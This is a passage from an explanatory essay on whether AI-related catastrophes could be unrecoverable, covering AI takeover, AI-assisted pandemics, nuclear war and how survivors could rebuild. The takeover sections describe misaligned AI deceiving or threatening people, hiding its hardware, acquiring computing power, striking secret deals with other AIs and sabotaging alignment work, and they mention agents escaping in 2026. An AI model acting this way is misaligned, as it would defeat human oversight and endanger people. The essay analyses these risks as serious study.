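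Carlsmith replied that most of the computing goes into training a system, so a trained one might be dangerous with only a small share of that computing power. It could also improve its own software so that it needed less. It might hide or defend its machines, and it could buy or steal more computing power or persuade people to give it more. Governments might not be sure that anything was wrong, or might find that the computers they needed to destroy belonged to powerful companies or to another country.

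How much this dependence helps people varies with which supplies they can cut off and how quickly. A data center without electricity stops working as soon as its backup power runs out, but one that receives no new chips can run for years on the ones it has. So people could stop an AI quickly if they still controlled the power grid and knew where to cut the power. Control of chip factories would mainly let them limit how much the AI could grow.

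Either way, the AI eventually stops depending on humans. A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a LessWrong discussion of a later scenario, suggests that AI systems could build their own chip and memory factories once someone allowed it. He adds that they would control resources directly once enough military power was on their side to stop anyone from taking them back.

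While an AI depends on human labor, people seem better protected from extinction than from losing control. An AI that killed its power engineers too soon would destroy itself, but it could get their labor without killing anyone, by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Bales argues that peaceful trade might often serve an AI better than force, because people would fight back and might have AI help of their own. That would make a violent takeover less likely while the AI still needs people. Trade is less reassuring in the long run if, as in *AI 2027*, it consists of people building the robots that will replace them.

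### Whether other AI systems would side with people

A misaligned AI attempting a takeover would probably face other AI systems as well as humans, since many such systems would exist by then. Aschenbrenner expected specialized systems for cyber defense, military systems loyal to rival countries, and language models that could help make other AI safe. He thought it would be fairly easy to tell one system to fight another, and implausible that so many different systems would all fail in the same way. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's final attack is far from certain to work once the defenders also have advanced AI.

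Carlsmith answered that many AI systems could be misaligned for the same reason, that nobody had worked out how to align them. They wouldn't have to conspire. He compared humans to chimpanzees, who have no say in what happens to the world even though people compete with one another and no one person rules it. Humans could end up in the same position among competing AIs. He therefore regarded using some misaligned systems to restrain others as "a temporary fix if it works at all", unless people also found a way to build aligned systems that could keep up with the rest.

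Daniel Kokotajlo responded to Buterin along similar lines in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong discussion. In the takeover ending, nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone, so the AI that Buterin's defenders have would not really be loyal to them. Someone might discover how to build an aligned human-level AI in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and Agent-5 might well sabotage the work.

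This reply works within the story, which assumes that alignment fails everywhere, but it is less convincing as a prediction. If even one country or company had powerful AI that reliably did what it was told, people would have its help against an attempted takeover, and the outcome would be much less certain. The two AIs in *AI 2027* also make a binding secret deal, which human rivals often fail to do. Real AIs might fail as well, or one might gain more by exposing the other. Even Carlsmith took some comfort from the prospect of complicated bargaining between people and AI systems that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful.

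The 2026 incidents offer only slight evidence on this point. Hundreds of agents cooperated without anyone asking them to, but they came from a single developer and had little reason to oppose each other. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project gave OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, because it no longer expected one company to dominate. A closer race gives people more potential allies among the AI systems, but it may also make each company less willing to stop and check whether its own system is an ally.

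### Survivors who are not in control

People could survive a takeover without ever recovering from it. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive on average, across outcomes that range from almost no deaths to everyone's. Greenblatt also estimates a chance of about 25% that a takeover would lead to human extinction within 300 years, but calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

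Greenblatt considers three causes of death. AI systems might kill people to win or to secure their position afterward. They might later build so much industry that Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Less probably, they might have aims that directly involved killing people. He puts the chance of extinction at about 15% from industrial expansion alone and about 25% from all three causes. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the expected share of people killed to about half.

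Greenblatt doesn't think extinction is nearly certain, because keeping people alive would require little from AI systems. It would probably delay their industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a very slight reason to spare people might therefore be enough. An AI might care about them a little, or expect some other powerful being, such as an alien civilization, to reward it for keeping them alive. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that such small motives exist and are sufficient.

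One commenter on the post puts the chance that AI systems would care about humans even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argues that developers good enough at alignment to produce an AI with genuine concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a serious objection, but training could also partly succeed and leave an AI with some concern for people as well as aims that conflict with theirs. A commenter in an older discussion, *But why would the AI kill us?*, is closer to Greenblatt's view and thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is nearer 50% than 99%.

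Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction is not a chance of recovery, because he says that survivors would still be disempowered. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. Survivors might live in a shelter on a ruined planet, or only as digital copies of their brains. There could be billions of them, but the AI would control the force and production they would need to remove it.

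An AI with a very slight concern for people might keep them alive because doing so would take almost none of its resources. That concern is a poor reason to expect people to regain control, because giving them back decisive power over the future could keep the AI from achieving any of its other goals. It might let them govern themselves on Earth, which would take up little land or energy by its standards, but people with full freedom could build a rival AI. To be safe, it would have to keep the ability to stop them, and they would have no way to take that ability away.

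## A pandemic engineered with AI's help

A pandemic could kill as many people as an AI takeover, but unlike survivors of a takeover, its survivors would not face an AI opponent that could think ahead and had reason to keep them powerless. The worry here is misuse, in which people deliberately cause harm with AI that works as they intend. A state, a terrorist group or a skilled individual might use AI to help make a dangerous pathogen and then release it.

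### What AI might add

A group that wants to start a pandemic needs knowledge, materials, practical skill and enough secrecy to finish the work. AI can most obviously help with knowledge. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* argues that AI could make planning, troubleshooting and coordination faster and cheaper for people who already mean harm. The article adds that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

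In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). This is some evidence that people are trying to use AI in worrying ways, but it doesn't establish what the scientists intended, because much legitimate research on diseases could support weapons too.

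Specialized models can also help design organisms. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genetic sequences to compose complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect bacteria, not people. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), RAND biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra discusses what such tools could mean for defense and hopes they will also speed up the search for treatments.

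AI could let more people make pathogens that already exist, or help experts make pathogens worse than any nature has produced. Wider access to known pathogens would mainly raise the chance of a catastrophe. New kinds of pathogen might also raise the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, would be unrecoverable.

### How much AI helped beginners in a laboratory

The best public evidence on beginners comes from an eight-week randomized trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 had internet access and the leading AI models of the time, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps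 of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). That difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less successful, but it is also weak evidence that AI had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

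After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly reduce the success rate or more than double it. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. For instance, 69% of them grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55% of the others.

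Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. RAND and the nonprofit SecureBio later analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The YouTube ratings might suggest that the main obstacle was manual skill, which is easier to learn by watching someone. But if wrong advice held people back, more accurate models could help them more.

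The trial could overstate or understate what real attackers could do with AI's help. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they did the steps as separate exercises, so real attackers would have a harder time. But the models tested are now more than a year old, and real attackers might be more skilled or motivated than students working for an hourly wage. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also provides almost no evidence about experts, who would be most able to design something new.

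### What developers say about their newest models

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A "CB-1" model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report released with the model on September 1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. The *System Card* (2026) for that model explains that several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved.

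Anthropic still placed its next model, Mythos 5.2, below CB-2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams of scientists worked with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how novel its ideas were.

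Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, whereas a model now has to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Either way, a model can fall short of CB-2 and still greatly help a capable team. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below the threshold.

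OpenAI draws a similar line between "High" and "Critical" capability. It treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, and on October 30 it gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for approved biology laboratories. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) explains that the two have identical weights and differ in what they will answer and who may use them. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, Rosalind refused 9% of the questions and answered 78% correctly, while Astra refused 29% and answered 63% correctly. Much of the gap therefore comes from refusals, which someone might find a way around, and very little from differences in knowledge.

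None of these ratings measures the chance of a pandemic. The companies that sell the models produce them, mostly from written answers and plans rather than laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI has also begun to test how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself in simulation, using benign organisms. If AI could run real laboratories, a group would no longer need people with the manual skills that most of the novices lacked.

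### What earlier pandemics left behind

History offers three useful comparisons. The figures below are rough, and historians disagree widely about the older ones.

| Pandemic | Deaths | What recovered | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death in Europe, 1347–1351 | A third to a half of the population | Population, within about two centuries; most states, towns and universities survived | The old balance between landlords and laborers in much of western Europe |
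| Epidemics in the Americas after 1492 | Up to 90% of Indigenous people by about 1600, with war and forced labor adding to the toll | Indigenous population, in part | The Aztec and Inca states, many languages, and Indigenous control of most of the land |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | About 50 million people, or 3% of the world | Population and economies, within years | Little at the level of whole societies |

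The 1918 influenza killed well under 10% of the world's population, the threshold for a global catastrophe. The Black Death may have killed close to 10%, and Europe still recovered, although plague kept returning for more than three centuries. Survivors of the Black Death had the same fields, tools and books, shared among far fewer people. Wages rose so much that England passed laws to hold them down.

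In the Americas, disease killed a larger share of people, but disease alone probably doesn't explain why so much was never recovered. Spanish and other European conquerors arrived with the epidemics. They took land, forced survivors to work and replaced their governments, often before the population could recover. Without the conquerors, the survivors would presumably have rebuilt their own societies, as Europeans did after the plague. So in the worst case on record, the people weakened by a pandemic also faced an organized opponent.

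None of these diseases was designed to kill as many people as possible. Their history shows that societies sometimes recover from enormous death tolls, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the damage an engineered pandemic could do.

### Why it is hard to kill everyone

An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other, on average. As people die or become immune, fewer are left to infect, and the epidemic shrinks. The simplest textbook model assumes that everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behavior. In that model, if each infected person at first infects three others, about 6% of people never catch the disease. Even if every infection were fatal, nearly 500 million of today's population would survive. If each infected person at first infects six others, only about 0.25% escape, or some 20 million people.

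People mix unevenly. Some live on remote islands, at polar research stations or in communities that rarely meet outsiders, and others are at sea for months. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach all of these groups even as the travel that spread it was breaking down.

People also respond to danger. During the 1918 pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighboring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population. In the example above, people could stop the epidemic by cutting their contacts by more than two thirds, and a disease that killed almost everyone it infected would give them a very strong reason to do so.

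Natural variation in immunity is another barrier, because a pathogen that kills most people may spare a few. In 1950 Australian authorities released a virus to control the country's rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common, because a rabbit that lives longer has more time to pass the virus on. The remaining rabbits had also begun to evolve resistance, and their numbers partly recovered. Humans reproduce far more slowly than rabbits, so evolved resistance would help them much less within a lifetime, but they can make vaccines.

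A designed threat might weaken all of these barriers. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing the host is usually a side effect that may even hinder their spread. A designer could aim for harm directly, look for combinations of traits that rarely occur together in nature, and take people's likely defenses into account. If the disease spread widely before anyone noticed it, people would have less time to isolate themselves. But designing for several aims at once is difficult, and nobody could test the result on the whole human species. A pathogen would also keep evolving after its release and might lose the properties its makers wanted.

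### RAND's test of extinction scenarios

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes the 2025 RAND study he led on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team hypothesized that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

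The researchers could not rule out extinction from a pathogen. They thought an engineered attack might in principle come close to 100% lethality and spread quickly around the world. Even so, a pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, many more than the few thousand who might be enough to continue the species. To cause extinction, an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Vermeer considers pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, though he thinks all three are highly unlikely to cause extinction.

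This was a structured exercise in expert judgment, so it produced no probability. The participants could not think of a complete route to extinction, but that is weaker evidence against one if the attacker plans better than they do. The study also covered only extinction. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly, a city of a million people would have about 100 left, with no working power, water or food supply. The species would probably survive, but whether those people could rebuild a civilization is a separate question, which also arises after a nuclear war.

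The study also examined what an AI could do if it intended to kill everyone. Such an AI would keep acting after the first wave of deaths. Most people who might misuse AI don't want to kill everyone. A government or a terrorist group usually wants some of its own side to live, and even a group that wanted everyone dead would be at risk from its own pathogen.

### Mirror bacteria

The strongest candidate for lasting biological harm is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

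*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December, warned that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Its 38 authors included scientists who had been working toward mirror life. Immune systems detect and destroy microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium or break it down. Two of the paper's authors wrote in Think Global Health that it could resist many of the body's defenses. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check would probably be unable to infect it, for much the same reason.

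McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* summarizes the claims of the technical report that accompanied the article: mirror organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect people and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that Kate Adamala, the article's lead author, fears irreversible damage to ecosystems.

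Mirror bacteria that lived in soil and water would not need people to survive. An ordinary epidemic ends when the pathogen runs out of people to infect, but survivors could not wait for these bacteria to die out. The bacteria would become harder to remove as they spread, and if they also killed crops, survivors would lose part of their means to rebuild. Mirror bacteria could therefore prevent recovery for a very long time, even if no one intended that.

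Critics have replied that the danger is remote. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, agrees that mirror life is probably some way off, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years. JCVI's *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) puts the capability at least a decade away. Adamala replies that she could list the remaining steps, and that they don't depend on scientific breakthroughs that might never come. AI that sped up biological research could shorten these estimates, whether or not the people using it meant any harm.

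Another objection is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most nutrients in nature have the wrong form for it. That could slow it down considerably, but some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and natural bacteria can live on them. Chemists also worry that restrictions could extend to individual mirror-image molecules, which are promising as medicines and cannot reproduce. The warning is about whole organisms, so someone can accept it and still support work on those molecules.

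Researchers can't test how well mirror bacteria would grow in the wild without creating them. The case for permanent harm therefore rests on reasoning from known biology, and it could be wrong about that growth. It also doesn't show that everyone would die. Some antibiotics might still work, and people with enough energy and equipment might live and grow food in sealed buildings. But if the predictions are even roughly correct, mirror bacteria could do more permanent damage than any ordinary pathogen.

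### A pathogen does not plan

A virus can't work out where survivors are hiding, cut their communications or pretend to be harmless until they come out. It evolves, but natural selection favors the variants that spread best, which aren't necessarily the ones that kill the most people. Survivors can study the virus, and their position usually improves as they gain immunity and develop treatments, whereas the position of people living under a misaligned AI would probably get worse.

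An engineered pandemic therefore seems much less likely to be unrecoverable than a takeover, even if both killed the same number of people. The main exception is a pandemic that an AI uses as one of its weapons, as in both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable. The survivors would then be in a position more like that of the peoples of the Americas after 1492, and it makes more sense to count the event as a takeover.

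Human attackers could also strike again whenever people rebuilt, but they would need laboratories, supplies and electricity, which a pandemic that brought down civilization would take from them too. Repeated attacks seem more dangerous in a world that stays mostly intact, or one that has rebuilt its industry and still has the instructions for making the pathogen.

### Whether defenders can keep up

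Some argue that attackers outpace defenders, partly because an attacker needs to succeed only once. AI might produce a new design in days, whereas it took about eleven months to get from the Covid virus's genetic sequence to the first widely authorized vaccines, and longer to manufacture billions of doses. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could also design agents that escape existing methods of tracing an attack to its source.

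Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more hopeful in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He points out that besides finding the information they need, biological attackers have to get materials, produce the weapon and distribute it without getting caught. He recommends early detection of new viruses, vaccines that can be ready quickly, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if no attack comes.

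Barak expects AI to favor defenders in cybersecurity but is less sure about the balance in biology. He also expects openly available models to keep improving, so developers won't always be able to keep dangerous information from people who want it. He thinks refusals like those of Astra and Rosalind can give people time to build other defenses. Hindustan Times reports that RAND also argues that no single safeguard is enough. The British government has committed £100 million to a laboratory that will work on both medicines and protection against misuse.

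The balance between attack and defense affects how many people die more than whether the catastrophe is permanent. Defenders have to protect almost everyone to prevent a catastrophe, and protection that arrived after six months could come too late for billions of people, but recovery only requires protecting enough people, in enough places, with the skills and supplies to start again. Stockpiled masks and filtered air could protect that many people even from an unknown pathogen, because they block particles whether or not anyone has identified the pathogen. They would be less useful against mirror bacteria, because people would have to keep them working for as long as the bacteria remained outside.

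## Nuclear war or infrastructure collapse set off by AI

Survivors of a nuclear war or worldwide infrastructure failure would face many of the same problems as survivors of a pandemic, but they might also have lost power stations, factories and several harvests. Fallout and a failed power grid would not deliberately obstruct recovery, so it would depend mainly on whether enough people survived and kept the means to rebuild.

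### How AI could contribute

Nuclear-armed states could use AI to interpret data from early-warning satellites, advise commanders or guide weapons. A warning system might mistake something harmless for an attack. A Soviet one did in 1983, when it reported five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. An officer who trusted an AI system might be less willing to overrule it. AI could also increase the danger without making mistakes. If it got better at finding submarines and mobile launchers, a state that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would have a reason to fire early.

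In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still allows AI to provide warnings and advice, which affect what the human in charge believes. Early in 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported that leading language models, playing opposing leaders in simulated crises, used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. This is weak evidence about real wars because the models' choices had no real consequences. There is no public evidence that any state lets AI decide on a launch.

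AI could also disable power, finance or supply networks, either through an error that spreads or because someone uses it to attack many systems at once. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers were spying, and the agents that escaped in 2026 weren't trying to disable anything either, but sabotage often begins with the same kind of access.

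People can recover quickly from a blackout if the equipment is intact. Almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, with no sign that AI or a cyberattack was responsible, and most customers had it back by the next morning. Engineers could draw power from the French and Moroccan grids. After a worldwide failure, there would be no working neighboring grid to draw on, and large transformers can take more than a year to replace. Cities would run short of food and clean water long before the replacements arrived. But nearly everyone would be alive at the start, including the people who know how to repair the networks, so some regions would probably get them working again before the whole world collapsed. If an AI kept sabotaging the repairs, people would have to stop it first.

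### Famine after a nuclear war

Most deaths from a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger, because burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories each country would have left after six hypothetical wars, each producing between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

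These figures are for the period after stored food runs out, and they assume that countries stop trading food. Xia and colleagues found that wasting less food would help only a little, but they did not model larger changes, such as switching to hardier crops or growing seaweed. The amount of soot is probably the most disputed input. In 2018 a Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Jon Reisner modeled a regional nuclear war and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

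Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people, as many as were alive in 1960. People often associate permanent collapse with losses of 99% or more. To reach that level, something else would have to kill most of the survivors, such as a pandemic, or hunger and fighting after food systems failed.

### How many people would be left

The table starts from a world population of 8 billion. The historical dates are approximate, especially the early ones.

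| Share killed | Survivors | When the world had about as many people | What people had built by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | Mid-1700s | Large states and world trade, just before industrialization |
| 99% | 80 million | 2500 BC | Cities, writing and the Great Pyramid |
| 99.9% | 8 million | Before 5000 BC | Farming villages, but no states |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Long before farming | Scattered bands of foragers |

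William MacAskill thinks the survivors of a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would probably recover, because they would be much better off than people in 2500 BC. They would have machines, buildings and written knowledge, and there is a decent chance that some of them would be engineers or chemists. This account of his view comes from A Happier World's video about the chapter on collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

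On the other hand, people in 2500 BC already knew how to live in their world, whereas many survivors would never have grown their own food. Where the survivors lived would also matter. Egypt may have had only one or two million people when it built the Great Pyramid, but they lived close together along the Nile. Eight million survivors could sustain several states of that size if they gathered in fertile places, but they might struggle to sustain one if they were spread evenly across the planet.

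### Could so few people survive?

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered it exceedingly unlikely that humanity would die out within about a generation of a catastrophe that killed 50% of people but left buildings and the climate intact. She thought extinction was still very unlikely if 90% died in a war that also caused a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99% died. She guessed that extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. These are subjective judgments, and she spent only one to ten hours on most of the questions behind them.

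The first obstacle to recovery is inbreeding. Rodriguez estimates that a population needs a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of men and women, to avoid dangerous levels of it. Today's roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Their population grew rapidly despite higher rates of several inherited diseases.

The survivors would also have to find each other. If 800,000 people were living in bands of ten across the world, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire, an English county, to meet another. They would probably meet sooner, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Fear of disease or violence might keep them apart, but Rodriguez doubts that thousands of separate groups would all avoid each other for a generation.

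Rodriguez also works out how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose the 800,000 survivors form 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^80, or about 45%. If each group instead has a 90% chance of dying out, the highest figure she finds plausible for groups of that size, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

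Rodriguez's estimates depend heavily on the assumption that each group of survivors would live or die independently of the others. If there is a 10% chance of something that would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges this, but thinks that droughts, storms and outbreaks would usually affect only some of the survivors. A hostile AI hunting people would threaten all of them, so her low estimates of extinction risk don't apply to a war that an AI started in order to take over.

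### Farming without industry

Survivors could live on leftover food and fuel while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period", a term from Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization. With billions of survivors, the supplies would last between a few months and a year. With 800,000, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, although much of the food would spoil first.

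Most survivors of a moderate catastrophe might die afterward. In one example, which Rodriguez considers unlikely, a pandemic kills half the world and every country's critical systems then fail. Hunger and fighting over supplies reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million, a total loss of about 99% to 99.9% of the world's population. A long infrastructure collapse could cause similar losses without killing many people at first.

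Some survivors would already know how to grow food. Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who mainly grow food for themselves. In the same example, she expects more than 50 million of the survivors to have the land, tools and skills to continue farming. Others would have to learn quickly, and people in unfamiliar conditions have sometimes failed to do so. In the 1840s more than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, although Inuit had lived there for generations. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that such expeditions had lacked and found almost all of it. But beginners would still need practice, and those whose first harvest failed might die before they could plant again.

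A nuclear winter would make farming much harder. In the models Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. Farming might remain possible in parts of Australia, New Zealand, South America and central Africa. Elsewhere people would depend on stored food, fishing or cold-tolerant crops for about a decade at most, until the soot cleared.

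Radiation seems less likely to prevent recovery. Rodriguez scales down an older estimate to suggest that today's American and Russian arsenals could cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land with lethal fallout. A very large number of people could live in that area, but most farmland would remain usable. Reactors might also melt down if left unattended, though many places are far from any reactor.

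### Lost knowledge

Societies can forget important skills even when surrounded by examples. Europeans could see the Pantheon and the Colosseum, but according to *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022), people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824. Rodriguez wrote this second study in 2019 and 2020 and later published it as a draft, warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

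Small populations are especially likely to lose skills. Most students end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and a small group may have no student who becomes better. Surgery or chip-making could disappear within a generation because much of the skill they require isn't written down.

Books are the main reason to expect a better outcome this time. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that have no nuclear weapons and no alliance with a state that does. Around 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries. Survivors could learn about germs, crop rotation and basic chemistry without rediscovering them. They could also take old machines apart. The first precise metal screws took two to three centuries to develop, but a scavenged one can be used to make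 many more. Knowledge that exists only in data centers would be much less useful, because people would need electricity and working computers to read it.

### Is there enough fuel to industrialize again?

The first industrial societies ran on coal that people could reach with simple tools, and later generations have burned much of it. MacAskill (2022) was optimistic about recovery except in a world that had used up its fossil fuels, and cited an essay in which Dartnell concluded that reindustrializing without them would be difficult.

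An essay entered in a 2023 contest on AI risk claims, while discussing engineered pandemics, that losing 95% of humanity would be enough to make civilization collapse, because the remaining fossil fuels are hard to extract without heavy machinery. A 95% loss would leave 400 million people, roughly as many as in the late Middle Ages. That is enough to support large states, and there could still be mines, dams and power stations that some survivors knew how to run. Fuel would become a serious obstacle only if the survivors first lost their industry and had to rebuild it. The essay doesn't explain why a 95% loss would cause this.

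Some coal also remains near the surface. In 2018 a single surface mine in Wyoming, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons, which Rodriguez notes is twice what Britain produced in 1850. At Britain's 1850 output per person, that would supply about 40 million people. The mine uses enormous machines, and survivors with picks and carts would dig far less, at least at first. However, British miners in 1850 also dug mostly by hand, much of it deep underground.

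Survivors could supplement coal with charcoal, which burns hotter and is renewable, and with water and wind power. Charcoal takes a lot of forest, so it would suit a small population better than a large one. Survivors far from a coal field would also have trouble getting coal, but Australia, one of the places where people would be most likely to survive a nuclear winter, has large surface coal mines.

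The claim about 95% therefore seems wrong for a collapse that happened soon. It is more convincing to say that the longer people burn the coal that is easiest to mine before a collapse, the harder it will be to rebuild afterward, whatever share of the population dies. Rodriguez thinks there is enough fuel to recover once or a few times, but is much less sure there is enough to recover many times.

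### How long rebuilding might take

Farming began independently in several parts of the world once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so people would probably develop it again if they lost it. It is harder to judge whether they would industrialize again, because industrialization has begun only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to industrializing. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention.

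Rodriguez assumes that a farming society would take 10,000 years on average to industrialize, about as long as it took the first time. She then divides this by a factor for what the old civilization would leave behind. Knowledge might make recovery 1.1 to 2 times as fast, and faster population growth might add another factor of 1.1 to 3. She estimates a factor of 5 to 10 for surviving institutions and values. With smaller adjustments for resources and any hostility to technology, she gets a total speedup of about 3 to 90 times, so recovery would take between 100 and 3,700 years.

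The figure for institutions has the largest effect, and she calls it very speculative. Without it, her other factors would make recovery between about half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time, giving a range of roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

Rodriguez estimates that humanity has a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering before a natural disaster wipes it out. But she assumes that people will eventually industrialize if they survive for long enough, so her estimate doesn't account for anything that might permanently prevent it. In 2022 she said she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years. No stockpile would last that long, though one could last through a nuclear winter.

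If nobody ever rebuilt industry, people might still govern themselves and, in that limited sense, control their own future. But they would have very few options and no defense against a large asteroid. *Irrecoverable collapse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that permanently losing technology could be almost as bad as extinction, because it might reduce the number of future lives by about 99.9%.

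### What kind of society would recover

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk" in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on A Happier World's post that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. He thinks it is more important to ask which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's.

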